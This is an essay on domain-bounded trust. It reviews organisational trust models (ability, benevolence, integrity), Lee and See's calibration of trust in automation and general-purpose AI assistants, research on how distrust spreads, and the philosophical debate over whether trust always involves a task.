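# Domain-bounded trust: whether trust in a person or an AI system should be limited to particular tasks

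## What it means to trust someone within a domain

Domain-bounded trust is trust that holds for a stated range of tasks or circumstances and implies nothing about trust outside that range. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone going on holiday who might trust a neighbour to water a plant but not to look after a daughter. If this person were asked "do you trust your neighbour?", neither yes nor no would be quite right, because the question doesn't name a task. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) asks the more specific question, "trust them to do what?", which also applies to a doctor, a bank, an autopilot or an AI assistant.

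### The basic terms

The trustor is the one who trusts, and the trustee is the person, institution or system being trusted. A domain is the range of tasks and circumstances that the trust covers. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (Alfano and Huijts, 2020) describes a domain as a field of practical concern and activity with a definite scope. So the domain in the example includes both watering the plants and the holidaymaker's concern to find them alive in September.

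Trust has competing definitions. Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will perform a particular action that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. They reserve the word for trustees that act with a will of their own, so a farmer who sows a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not, in their sense, trust the weather. The engineers Lee and See define trust more broadly in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people use autopilots and similar systems. They describe it as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Both definitions refer to something the trustee is expected to do, "a particular action" in the first and helping with the trustor's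 goals in the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the trustee. A careful, honest neighbour who moved in last week may be trustworthy even though nobody trusts her yet. Alfano and Huijts start from the philosopher Karen Jones's definition, which ties trustworthiness to a domain: a person is trustworthy toward someone in a given domain if she is competent there and would treat the fact that the other person is counting on her as a compelling reason to act as expected. By that definition, the neighbour can be trustworthy about plants and untrustworthy about children. This is no criticism of her character, since perhaps she just knows nothing about toddlers.

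Reliance means acting on the expectation that someone or something will perform, with or without trust. Lee and See treat it as behaviour, and they point out that an operator may trust an automated controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. *Public Trust* (2013) illustrates the four combinations of trust and reliance with examples from university life: one can trust a colleague without finding her reliable, rely on another whom one finds untrustworthy, do both with a best friend, and do neither with the dean. The philosopher O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that when people cannot opt out, their actions are poor evidence of whether they trust.

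Many philosophers define trust more strictly than engineers do. On the usual philosophical view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, trust is reliance plus some extra factor, which shows in how people react to failure. People feel betrayed when a friend lets them down, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. Philosophers disagree about whether the extra factor is good will, a commitment or something else. Jones wrote in 1996 that one can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", which leaves it unclear where an AI assistant falls. Readers who prefer to speak only of relying on software still have to decide whether good performance on one task is a reason to rely on it for another.

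### Three questions that look like one

When somebody says that trust is domain-specific, they could be answering any of these:

- Does the concept of trust include a task, so that "I trust her" is always short for "I trust her to do such-and-such"?
- Do people in fact limit their trust to domains?
- Ought they to?

Kramer and Cook, in *Trust and Distrust in Organizations*, follow the political theorist Russell Hardin in treating trust as a relation between the person who trusts, the person trusted, and a domain or context. Some philosophers reply that plain "A trusts B" is the more basic notion. Whichever view is right, very little follows about how to act. Even if all trust is tied to a particular task, someone going on holiday could trust a neighbour to water the plants, and also trust her to look after a child, for the same reason, that the plants did well last year.

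O'Neill thinks that people draw careful distinctions all the time about whom to trust with what. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach her child arithmetic but not citizenship, her doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack, or her bank with a current account but not her life savings. She argues that pollsters who ask about trust in "teachers" or "banks" push people into averaging these judgements, which hides the distinctions. Her complaint about polls is fair, but her examples only show what a thoughtful person might do. We would need evidence about behaviour to know how often people draw such distinctions when they are busy, or when the trustee has just done something impressive.

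On the third question, O'Neill's view is that placing trust intelligently means getting some sense of others' competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters", according to the summary of her research in REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study for the British government's assessment of university research. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she mentions friends who are competent and honest but whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they forget. This is advice about how to trust well, so a survey of how people actually trust could neither confirm nor refute it. Alfano and Huijts say that moving from describing trust to evaluating it requires a theory of when trust is warranted. Without one, a finding that most people confine their trust tightly would leave open whether they were ignoring good evidence, and a finding that most people let it spread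 could show either a mistake or a sensible way to save effort.

The three are easy to confuse because the same few words can express all of them. Mayer and colleagues describe a technical expert whose coworkers trust them with analysis but perhaps not with a first call to an important customer, and conclude that "trust is domain specific". This could be about the concept of trust, about what coworkers do, or about what would be wise. Later in the article, they separately ask whether trust on one task will increase trust on an unrelated task when the trustor has no data about the second.

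Trust transfer occurs when experience of a trustee in one domain changes trust in the same trustee in another. Strictly domain-bounded trust allows no transfer. This is a much stronger condition than the plant example requires, because a holidaymaker whose neighbour kept the ferns healthy all summer may think slightly better of the neighbour as a babysitter and still not let them babysit.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

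Lee and See offer three terms for the ways trust can go wrong, which help in judging whether someone's trust is well placed.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do. People who trust a system more than its capability warrants (overtrust) use it where they shouldn't, while those who trust it too little (distrust) reject a system that would have helped. One of Lee and See's examples of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) describe calibration as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness.

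Resolution is how much trust changes with real differences in capability. If a factory operator sees one machine succeed 95 times in 100 and another 60 times in 100, but trusts the better machine only slightly more, the operator's resolution is poor.

Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the trustee or a particular occasion, rather than to the trustee as a whole. It can be functional or temporal. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity may trust a car's lane-keeping but not its automatic parking. If the driver's trust also has high temporal specificity, they trust the lane-keeping less in heavy rain, when the camera detects lane markings poorly, and more again when the rain stops.

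The three can differ, as an invented example shows. A program answers 95 of 100 arithmetic questions and 55 of 100 legal questions correctly. Three people use it for both, and each expects a certain number of correct answers.

| | Actually right | Ana expects | Ben expects | Chloe expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (of 100) | 95 | 75 | 77 | 55 |
| Law (of 100) | 55 | 75 | 73 | 95 |
| Total (of 200) | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

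Ana, Ben and Chloe are all perfectly calibrated over the whole set of questions, but each is wrong about both subjects. Ana's trust has no functional specificity because she applies one opinion of the program to both subjects. Ben distinguishes between the subjects, but his resolution is poor: he expects a difference of 4 correct answers when the actual difference is 40. Chloe distinguishes between them sharply but expects the program to do better on the legal questions, where it does worse, perhaps because its legal answers are more fluent.

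Ana's column shows that trust can match performance well overall and still be misplaced on a particular question. Chloe's shows that dividing trust by domain helps only if the divisions follow real differences, and the trustor needs some way of finding out what those are. Lee and See expect high specificity to make trust more likely to fit a given function at a given moment, but they add that people may need separate information about each level of a system to achieve it. Getting that information takes time, and sometimes people get it only through failures.

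### Where one domain stops and another starts

Subject matter is only one way to draw the boundary of a domain, and the example of the neighbour shows others.

We can define a domain of trust by subject matter, by difficulty within a subject, or by circumstances. Someone may water plants well, though nobody has seen her look after a cat or prepare a tax return. Some plants are also harder to care for than others. A spider plant will survive a missed week, while an orchid may rot if she overwaters it. And we might trust her in an ordinary June but not in a heatwave, or not in the fortnight when she works nights. Mayer and colleagues give an office example of changed circumstances, in which a mentor's skills stay the same but top management changes its philosophy, so the mentor can no longer do as much for a protégé's career.

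When the stakes differ, it is harder to tell whether trust is limited or only reliance. Suppose the holidaymaker owns a £5 fern and a £2,000 bonsai that need exactly the same care, and for each plant there is a one in fifty chance that the neighbour will forget it and kill it. The expected loss is 10p on the fern and £40 on the bonsai, so the holidaymaker may well leave her the fern and take the bonsai to a nursery. On the account that Mayer and colleagues give, this does not necessarily mean trusting her less with the bonsai. They have the trustor compare the level of trust with the risk perceived in the situation, and go ahead only if trust is the greater. The holidaymaker may therefore trust her equally with both plants but see too much risk in leaving her the bonsai. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether this is the reason or whether the holidaymaker trusts her less.

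In the plant-and-daughter example, minding a child differs from watering plants in subject, difficulty and stakes all at once. That makes the example persuasive, but a poor guide to which of these differences should matter.

What the neighbour has already done can be described narrowly or broadly. She kept the ferns alive all summer, which is a record of watering ferns, but also of looking after living things and of doing what she said she would do while nobody was watching. The last description would also apply to looking after the daughter. The ferns' survival doesn't determine which description to use, so anyone who says that trust should stay inside its domain needs to explain how wide the domain is.

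### Software that does many kinds of task

For most of the history of machines, a machine's maker decided in advance what people would trust it to do. A thermostat controls temperature, so its users don't have to decide which tasks to trust it with. Lee and See thought that trust becomes especially important when automation is more than a simple tool with clearly defined behaviour, because people then have to decide when to use it without fully understanding it. They were writing in 2004 about autopilots and process control, where each function usually had its own switch.

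A general-purpose AI assistant has no such switches. Within an hour, the same person may use it to draft a letter, check a spreadsheet, explain a clause in a lease and ask about a rash. All of this goes through one text box, under one product name and in much the same tone, so the user can change domains without noticing. People usually give some outward signs. The neighbour may hesitate when she hears about the daughter. Professions come with titles and training, and Lee and See note that the public trusts engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, without knowing much about any one engineer.

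Misjudging such a system also does more harm when people use it to make quick decisions. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes calibrating trust and reliance as a central challenge when AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, operate in settings where information comes from many sources and time is short.

Users can't test an AI system on every task before relying on it. There are too many tasks, and people often ask for help with things they don't know enough to check. If they treated each new kind of request as a fresh start, they would learn nothing from a year of daily use about whether to trust the system with the next one, but carrying all their trust over could lead them to sign a lease on its advice because it had written a good poem.

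## The ability, benevolence and integrity model, and which parts depend on the domain

When someone has done one kind of task well for a year, their work might show skill, good will toward us, or honesty, and how much it tells us about a different task depends on which of these we think it showed. Mayer and colleagues built their 1995 model of trust around these three qualities, which they call ability, benevolence and integrity. They define only ability by reference to a domain.

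Mayer, Davis and Schoorman drew ability, benevolence and integrity from earlier writers on trust. Some of those writers had explained trust by a single quality of the trustee, and one had named ten. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman argued that their three covered most of what the others had proposed. In a footnote, they point out a similar set in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where listeners judge a speaker by intelligence, character and goodwill.

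### One decision, step by step

An invented case shows how the parts of the model relate to each other. Ruth manages the pricing team at a packaging company. Daniel is the best analyst she has had, and she has to decide whether to send him alone to a first meeting with a supermarket chain that could become the company's largest customer.

Before Ruth knew anything about Daniel, her trust in him depended on her propensity to trust, meaning her general readiness to trust other people. Mayer and colleagues treat propensity as a stable trait, and they note that some people repeatedly trust where most of us would see no reason to, while others refuse in almost any circumstances. Once Ruth has evidence about Daniel, her propensity can still strengthen or weaken the effect of that evidence on her trust, so two managers with the same opinion of him may trust him to different degrees.

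Ability is the set of skills and characteristics that lets someone have influence "within some specific domain". Ruth has three years of Daniel's forecasts and thinks very highly of them. She has never seen him with a customer, and she has noticed that he interrupts people.

Benevolence is how much the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, apart from any selfish profit motive. Last spring Daniel stayed late to correct a mistake of Ruth's before the board saw it and told no one, so she believes he wishes her well.

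Integrity means that the trustee adheres to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. A salesman who always puts profit first follows a principle, but Ruth would credit him with integrity only if she accepted it. She judges Daniel's integrity by whether he does what he says he will, whether he has been consistent, and what other people tell her about him. He has always reported his own forecasting errors, including the embarrassing ones.

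Ruth could have learned about Daniel's integrity from his previous manager before he arrived, but she could learn about his benevolence toward her only after they had worked together. For this reason, Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship and benevolence to matter more over time.

Ruth's trust, which is a willingness to be vulnerable to what Daniel does, comes from these perceptions and her own propensity to trust. So far she has risked nothing. She then weighs her trust against the perceived risk of the meeting. In this model, that risk covers only factors outside her relationship with Daniel, such as how much the account is worth, whether a competitor is also bidding, and whether she could repair a bad first impression. If her trust is greater than the risk, she sends him. Mayer and colleagues call this step "risk taking in relationship" to distinguish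 the act from the willingness. If the risk is greater, she goes herself or goes along to keep an eye on him, which they would count as declining to take the risk.

What happens at the meeting then changes Ruth's opinion of Daniel's ability, benevolence or integrity, and so how much she trusts him next time. Mayer and colleagues say that a manager may put good or bad performance down to any of the three, depending on the situation. They do not pursue what this means for other tasks, but how far a failure damages Ruth's trust in Daniel beyond the task itself depends on how she explains it. Suppose the supermarket turns the company down. If Daniel bored the buyers by talking about regression models for forty minutes, Ruth will think less of him as a salesman but go on using his forecasts. If she discovers that he promised a discount he knew the company would never honour, she may start to doubt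 the forecasts too. And if he told the buyers that last year's pricing mistakes were all hers, she has reason to doubt his good will toward her in everything they do together, though another manager would have less reason to worry.

### Where the domain enters

Mayer and colleagues chose "ability" over "expertise" and "competence" because they thought the other two words suggested skills in one fixed domain, and they wanted to stress the particular task and situation. They describe trust as domain specific in the paragraph on ability, and the reason they give there concerns only ability.

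Benevolence is also limited, but by relationship rather than by task. Daniel's good will toward Ruth should be as strong at the customer's office as at his desk, but we can't infer from it how he will treat her successor.

The definition of integrity mentions neither a task nor a relationship. It does require the trustor to find the trustee's principles acceptable, so Ruth and a less scrupulous colleague could disagree about whether Daniel has integrity. But nothing in the definition suggests that Ruth should judge his integrity separately for forecasting and sales.

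When the task changes from analysis to a customer meeting, the definitions require Ruth to reconsider only her judgement of ability. Trust is domain specific in the model in the sense that ability varies by domain, but a good deal of trust can still carry over through benevolence and integrity. Mayer and colleagues say only this about whether trust carries over to an unrelated task: assessments of ability "may not generalize across dissimilar tasks or situations". They don't caution there against generalizing from someone's honesty, or specify how dissimilar the tasks have to be.

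How much trust carries over also depends on how the three factors combine. Suppose Ruth scores Daniel out of ten. For analysis she gives him 9 for ability, 8 for benevolence and 8 for integrity. For customer meetings she gives him 3 for ability and the same scores for the other two. If trust is the average of the three, it falls from 8.3 to 6.3, because his benevolence and integrity make up for much of the missing skill. If trust is only as high as the lowest score, it falls from 8 to 3 despite his high scores on the other two. Mayer and colleagues give no formula. They say that a perceived lack of any one factor can undermine trust, which favours using the lowest score, but also that a meaningful amount of trust may develop when the factors are not all high. They leave the question of how low each can go to later research. For a first meeting with a large customer, using the lowest score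 seems closer to how a sensible manager would think, since good intentions don't make up for repeatedly interrupting the buyer.

### Context and the three perceptions

Only ability is defined relative to a domain, but Mayer and colleagues say context affects how people perceive all three factors. An employee who finds that a new supervisor shares her attitudes will tend to see the supervisor as more benevolent. A middle manager who reverses an earlier decision may seem to lack integrity until the staff learn that the manager's superiors ordered the reversal.

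Context changes ability in a different way. A mentor who loses influence under new management really can do less, whereas the middle manager's integrity stayed the same and the staff had misread it. The manager's case shows that people need to know the circumstances before they judge someone's integrity. It doesn't show that integrity itself varies with circumstances.

Mayer and colleagues also remark that where an organisation controls its staff tightly, people may attribute good behaviour to the controls and learn little from it about the person. If auditors check every forecast Daniel produces, his accuracy still shows that he can forecast, but his honesty in the forecasts is weak evidence of how he will behave when alone with a customer. A record of integrity built under supervision may therefore carry over to other domains less well than the definition suggests.

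### Sitkin and Roth on why distrust spreads

Sitkin and Roth (1993), in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic “Remedies” for Trust/Distrust*, try to explain why formal rules, contracts and similar measures so often fail to restore trust. They distinguish task-specific reliability, which is whether someone can be counted on to do a particular job, from value congruence, which is whether an employee's beliefs and values are compatible with the organisation's culture. Rules address worries about reliability but not worries about values. Suppose that after a bad meeting Ruth required a second signature on every price quote. This would stop Daniel from misquoting a price through inexperience, but it would not reassure a manager who had decided that he sees nothing wrong with deceiving customers.

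*Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017), a review of research on distrust at work, describes how Sitkin and Roth distinguish violations of trust from distrust. Someone violates trust by disappointing expectations in one task or context, and formal remedies can repair this. Distrust arises when someone violates fundamental values, because other people then begin to doubt them in many contexts at once. Formal remedies suit distrust badly and can make it worse by increasing the distance people feel between one another.

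Sitkin and Roth illustrated the theory with the way organisations responded to employees with HIV/AIDS. A diagnosis is not evidence about a person's honesty or, in most jobs, about how well they work. But if colleagues come to believe that an employee with HIV/AIDS does not share their values, their distrust may extend to everything the employee does, without any evidence to justify it. The theory describes how far distrust spreads, but does not show that the spread is reasonable.

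Mayer and colleagues observe that value congruence is also narrower than integrity, because it compares the employee's values with the organisation's and not with the trustor's own principles. An accountant whose firm tolerates false invoices goes against its values by reporting them to the tax office, but a client who wants honest books would rate her integrity higher for it.

Some of the experiments that Guo and colleagues review fit the distinction between failures at a task and failures of values. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues found that trust was more likely to recover after a failure of competence if the person apologized, and after a failure of integrity if the person denied responsibility. One plausible reason is that an apology admits the fault, and people forgive an admitted lack of skill more easily than an admitted lie. In a 2011 study by Desmet and colleagues, compensation was most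 effective when it slightly exceeded the victim's loss, but the amount made no difference if deception had caused the loss.

Other findings in the same review are harder to reconcile with Sitkin and Roth. Cho reported in 2006 that competence did more to reduce distrust than to build trust, while benevolence did more to build trust than to reduce distrust. If distrust were mainly about values, we would expect something closer to the reverse. Ou and Sia (2009) created two websites for imaginary internet shops. They argued that helpful tips on photography would build trust in a camera seller and that broken links on the payment pages would create distrust, and their results supported this. A broken link looks like a failure at a task, but customers may have taken it as a sign of fraud, in which case their distrust would also involve values.

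Even doubts about skill alone may be hard to limit to one domain. The philosopher D'Cruz (2020), in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, agrees that one might distrust somebody with the wiring of a house but not with the plumbing. But he adds that such distrust also tends to spread across domains.

For a long time, there was little evidence that trust or distrust spreads from one domain to another. Latusek (2014), in *Distrust*, cites the social scientists Cook, Hardin and Levi for the view that nobody had shown empirically that trust spills over into neighbouring areas of life, and she says the spillover of distrust was also unproven. A year later, *Distrust in the Balance* traced how distrust between the judges and administrators of a reorganised court reinforced itself. This case study of one organisation concerns how distrust grows between two groups over time, which is not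 quite the same as distrust passing from one task to another.

### What later versions of the model did to the domain

In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis revisited their model and discussed context-specific models, in which researchers add variables that suit a particular setting. The domain has a larger role in these models because a change of setting can alter the list of factors as well as the scores a trustor gives them. In the 1995 model, it alters only the scores for the same three factors.

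Guo and colleagues report that the 2007 article used a supplier and a buyer to show how ability, benevolence and integrity contribute to trust between organisations. They also class it among works that treat trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. On that view, distrust is the low end of trust, so it can't spread while trust stays the same. If Ruth's loss of trust in Daniel extends to other tasks, it must be because of which of the three factors has fallen.

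Another group of models adds predictability. In *Trust in Technology*, McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009) trace this addition to work McKnight published with others from 1998 onward. In that work, a trustor may believe that someone is competent, benevolent, honest and predictable, meaning consistent enough that others can forecast what the person will do "in a given situation". Mayer and colleagues had argued that predictability alone cannot produce trust. If a boss always punishes the bearer of bad news, employees can predict the punishment and so do not want to bring it. McKnight and his co-authors avoid this difficulty by treating predictability as one belief among several.

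Adding predictability makes more of the model depend on the situation. In the 1995 model, consistent behaviour counts as evidence of integrity, which does not depend on the domain. If predictability is a separate belief about a given situation, Ruth can find Daniel completely predictable at his desk but have no idea what he will do over lunch with a buyer, without doubting his character.

The versions for technology go further. McKnight and colleagues start from the objection that people trust people and not technology, because technology has no will of its own, good or bad. They reply that trust can also rest on what something is capable of doing. We trust a brain surgeon mainly for her skill, they argue, since nearly every surgeon means well, and a pilot in bad visibility can trust the radar in much the same way. They therefore replace each belief about a person with one about a product:

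| Belief about a person | Belief about a technology | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Functionality | It has the features needed for the task |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness | It gives adequate and responsive help, for instance through a help menu |
| Integrity, predictability | Reliability | It consistently works properly |

Benevolence and integrity were the parts of the 1995 model that could justify extending trust from one task to another. Their replacements give little reason to do so. A good help menu in a spreadsheet program is no reason to think its forecasts are right, and a program may run for years without crashing and still contain a wrong formula.

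In McKnight and colleagues' model, trust can also extend across products. A user may have a general readiness to depend on technology, feel comfortable with the whole class of products to which a new one belongs, or believe that guarantees and support will put things right if it fails. The model does not divide trust within a single product. Its unit of trust is "a specific technology" such as Microsoft Excel, so the domain is everything the product does, and trust in Excel covers both adding up columns and fitting trend lines. A later article, *Trust in a specific technology* (McKnight, Carter and colleagues, 2011), tested measures of these beliefs empirically.

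Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015) report in *Technology, Humanness, and Trust* that some researchers studying technology ask about ability, benevolence and integrity, while others ask about functionality, helpfulness and reliability, and that earlier research had found effects for both sets. The choice matters for domain-bounded trust. Suppose an online shop's recommendation program has suggested three good cameras. A customer who concludes that it picks cameras reliably has learned nothing about how well it picks insurance, but one who concludes that it is honest has a reason to follow its advice on insurance too. Whether that is a good reason depends on whether the program can be honest.

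### How much each factor weighs

The 1995 article proposed the three factors but did not test whether each helps predict trust beyond the other two. Colquitt, Scott and LePine tested this in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007), using 132 independent samples from 119 articles, all of adults in task-focused settings. They averaged the correlations across samples, giving larger samples more weight and correcting for unreliable measurement. Then they estimated how strongly each factor predicts trust when the other factors and propensity to trust are held constant. The last two columns below give the correlations separately for trust in leaders and in coworkers.

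| | Correlation with trust | Separate weight | Leaders | Coworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | .67 | .39 | .68 | .62 |
| Benevolence | .63 | .26 | .63 | .51 |
| Integrity | .62 | .15 | .67 | .13 |
| Propensity | .27 | .12 | .21 | .37 |

Ability's separate weight of .39, the largest of the four, means that if two trustees are alike except that one seems more able by one standard deviation (a typical difference between ratings), people trust that one more by .39 of a standard deviation. The weights for benevolence and integrity add up to .41, so ability, the only one of the three defined in terms of a domain, counts for about as much as the other two combined.

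These figures may not predict how Ruth's trust in Daniel changes between tasks. The weights describe how ratings of trustworthiness and ratings of trust vary together across many respondents, and one manager's trust in one person may vary differently. If they did apply to Ruth, and she thought Daniel two standard deviations worse with customers than with numbers, her trust would fall by .78 of a standard deviation, and much of it would remain. This calculation also assumes that the factors simply add up. Colquitt and colleagues note that their method was ill suited to checking whether one factor changes the effect of another, so we cannot tell from their results whether Daniel's honesty would compensate for his manners.

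The figure of .13 for integrity among coworkers, far below the .67 for leaders, comes from only four samples totalling 897 people, and the results varied widely between samples. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that fairness and kept promises stand out more when one person has power over the other. They also compared types of job, using between one and seven samples for each figure. The uncorrected correlation between ability and trust was .64 in manufacturing and .41 in management, while for integrity it was .30 in manufacturing and .65 in management. They warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few studies. If the pattern is real, though, the domain can affect trust by changing how much character counts, even when the trustee's character stays the same. Ruth can check Daniel's forecasts against later sales, but she can't check what he says to a buyer when she isn't there, so his honesty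 matters more to her decision about the meeting.

In the model, the three factors affect risk taking only through trust. Colquitt and colleagues found this mostly true, but ability and integrity still predicted risk taking when trust was held constant, with weights of .12 and .15, compared with .25 for trust. Many of the studies collected all their measures at one time and from the same people, which can inflate correlations and leaves the direction of causation uncertain.

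The most important result for the question of domains may be how closely the three factors correlate. Ability correlated .62 with benevolence and .66 with integrity, and benevolence correlated .68 with integrity. This does not contradict Mayer and colleagues, who had said only that the three were separable. Perhaps able colleagues really are kinder and more honest on average. Or perhaps, as Colquitt and colleagues suspect, people filling in questionnaires struggle to separate factors that are distinct in theory. If so, a manager impressed by an analyst's forecasts may also rate his honesty more highly, and then trust him in domains where she has no evidence about him. The surveys cannot show this directly, because the standard questions about ability cover the trustee's job as a whole.

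### Bounded ability, unbounded character

The 1995 model and Sitkin and Roth's theory together suggest a simple rule that ability is limited to a domain but character is not. Someone who follows it would treat Daniel's skill with forecasts as no evidence of his skill with customers, but his honesty about forecasts as good evidence that he will be honest with customers. They would trust him less only in sales after a clumsy meeting, but less in everything after he lied to a buyer.

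Ability is specific to a domain almost by definition, though skills overlap, and an analyst who can explain a forecast to the board can probably explain one to a buyer. The claim that character carries over from one domain to another needs evidence. Mayer and colleagues do not mention domains in their definition of integrity, but people may still be more honest in some parts of their lives than in others. An analyst who reports every forecasting error may also inflate his expense claims.

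## The dispute over whether trust always involves a task

Ruth might tell a colleague that she trusts Daniel, and have no particular task in mind. Philosophers disagree about what she would mean. Most take the remark as shorthand for trusting him to do certain things, so on their view all trust has limits, even when nobody states them. A few hold that her trust in Daniel himself is more basic and explains why she trusts him to do those things.

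Philosophers call "A trusts B to do X" three-place trust because it relates a trustor, a trustee and a task. They call "A trusts B" two-place trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the distinction to Horsburgh in 1960 and lists Annette Baier, Richard Holton and Katherine Hawley among the many who have treated the three-place form as basic. Holton took this view in 1994, but by 2017 he was arguing against it.

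### What belongs in the third place

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier describes trust as a relation in which A trusts B with C, where C is something A values, such as a stamp collection, a child or A's own health. Most later writers make C an action instead. She reasons that nobody can look after everything they care about alone, and that anyone close enough to help look after a thing is also close enough to harm it. The trustee has some discretion over how to care for the thing, within limits, and can fail by doing too much as well as too little. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple, for example, has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good his intentions.

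Baier admits that her pattern distorts some cases. Suppose a reader glances at the strangers in a dark library, judges them harmless and walks in among the shelves. She seems to trust them with her bodily safety, and all she wants from them is to be left alone. But if one of them shoved her out of the way of falling books, she would be grateful, although he had not left her alone. It is hard to say exactly what she trusted him to do. Baier keeps the pattern anyway because she thinks it helps more than it hinders.

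On Russell Hardin's account, I trust you when I expect your own interests, usually an interest in keeping our relationship going, to give you a reason to look after mine. Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, points out that this reason covers only the interests I am counting on you to advance. A trustee who meddles in the rest of my life is more likely to end the relationship than one who ignores it.

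Jones herself puts a "domain of interaction" in the third place, because people seldom count on each other for one exact act. More often they have in mind a vaguely described project, or something they hope the other person will care for. For example, the neighbour with the watering can might arrive to find a burst pipe flooding the plants. If the holidaymaker trusted her only to water them, she may do that and go home, but if she was trusted with their care, she ought to find the stopcock.

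### Hawley's account of commitment

Hawley (2014) tried to explain trust and distrust together. On her definitions, which D'Cruz quotes in *Trust and Distrust*, to trust someone to do something is to think they are committed to doing it and to count on them to keep that commitment. Someone who distrusts them also thinks they are committed, but doesn't count on them. Neither attitude is appropriate where there is no commitment.

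In one of Hawley's examples, a colleague always brings too much lunch, so somebody else can live on his leftovers. If he eats it all himself one day, he owes no apology, because he never committed to feeding anyone. But if the two regularly eat together and he has described what he will bring tomorrow, the other person may reasonably feel betrayed when he brings nothing. Hawley also says that she doesn't rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, and that it would be offensive to conclude that she distrusts them.

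She understands commitment very broadly. Tallant, who uses counterexamples to argue that her account fails, quotes her as saying that commitments can be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and that some come with a role. The neighbour who promised to water the plants has presumably also made an unspoken commitment not to read the letters on the kitchen table.

Hawley then derives two-place trust, which specifies no task, from the three-place kind. Two-place trust is "reliance on someone to fulfil whatever commitments she may have". If the holidaymaker trusts the neighbour in this general way, the trust covers the plants and the letters but not the daughter, because the neighbour has never agreed to look after her. On this account, general trust is still limited, but by the neighbour's commitments rather than her skills.

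Oddly, this means that if the neighbour agreed to babysit on Saturday, a holidaymaker who trusted her generally would have to rely on her to meet that commitment, although nobody had learned anything about how she is with children. Hawley's partial answer is that being trustworthy includes trying to avoid commitments one isn't competent to fulfil. A trustworthy neighbour who knew nothing about toddlers would therefore have said no, but only if she was aware of her ignorance.

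### Faulkner's case for trusting the person first

Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, argues that the attitude of trust is more basic than three-place trust, which he regards as a hybrid of an action, relying on someone to do something, and the attitude behind it. The attitude can be directed at a person or at nobody in particular, as when we call someone trusting. For example, a daughter leaves her diary on her desk because she trusts her parents, without considering each thing they might do and deciding to trust them about it.

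Noonan (2021), in *No Trust is Hybrid*, replies that three-place trust needn't include any action. He imagines a party host whose friend Tom offers to buy the drinks. The host accepts only because Tom is going through a bad time and needs to feel needed, and he doesn't depend on Tom for the drinks. But he believes that Tom has made a commitment and will keep it, and he would be disappointed in Tom, not just in the party, if Tom forgot. This is trust without reliance, so it counts against both Hawley's definition and Faulkner's description. Noonan instead treats three-place trust as a pair of beliefs, that the trustee has a commitment and that he will meet it because he recognises it.

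Faulkner also argues from ordinary language. "A trusts B" can't mean that A trusts B to do everything, because there is always some limit to what we trust people to do. He says that no fixed list of actions would capture the meaning either. Noonan answers that the context supplies the list. When Noonan says he trusts his son, he means that he trusts him to do a range of things that matter to the family, such as giving Noonan a lift. This helps explain why "do you trust your neighbour?" is awkward to answer without context but easy to answer when someone is about to hand her the door key.

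Noonan seems to me right about what the words mean, but Faulkner has a point about explanation. If the daughter's trust in her parents just consists in trusting them not to read her diary, not to open her post and so on, it can't also be the reason she trusts them not to read the diary. A defender of the three-place view would have to find that reason elsewhere, for instance in her beliefs about their character or in their past behaviour. That seems possible, and her general opinion of them would then be a ground for trust rather than a second sort of trust.

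Faulkner's best-known argument starts from Baier's claim that a theory of trust shouldn't require concepts or abilities that a small child lacks. According to Faulkner, trusting someone to do something takes rather sophisticated thinking, such as imagining how that person sees one's dependence on her or recognising what she has committed herself to. An infant can't do this, but it can have confidence in its mother. He concludes that if infants trust, the basic form of trust doesn't involve a task.

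The argument works better against Hawley's commitment requirement than against the claim that trust always involves a task. An infant that cries and expects milk is expecting something in particular, and it needs no concept of a promise to do so. Noonan says that an infant trusts its mother as a dog trusts its master to feed it. He classes this as a simple belief about what someone will do, which is three-place in form because it includes a task, but amounts only to what philosophers call mere reliance. A drawback is that this excludes infants from trust in the full sense, whereas Baier wanted to include them. Noonan's description also fits feeding better than it fits an infant lying calmly in its mother's arms, expecting nothing in particular.

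Adult trust might involve a task even if infant trust does not, because what comes first in a life need not be the basis for understanding what comes later. Baier accepted infant trust and still used a three-place analysis. She also held, in a passage that *Baier's Hume* quotes, that we should start from automatic, unchosen trust and explain the "restriction or enlargements in the fields of what is trusted". For example, a child may begin by trusting its mother about everything and learn only later that she is bad at football. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, Jones criticised three-place analyses in 2004 for missing "basal trust", a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines.

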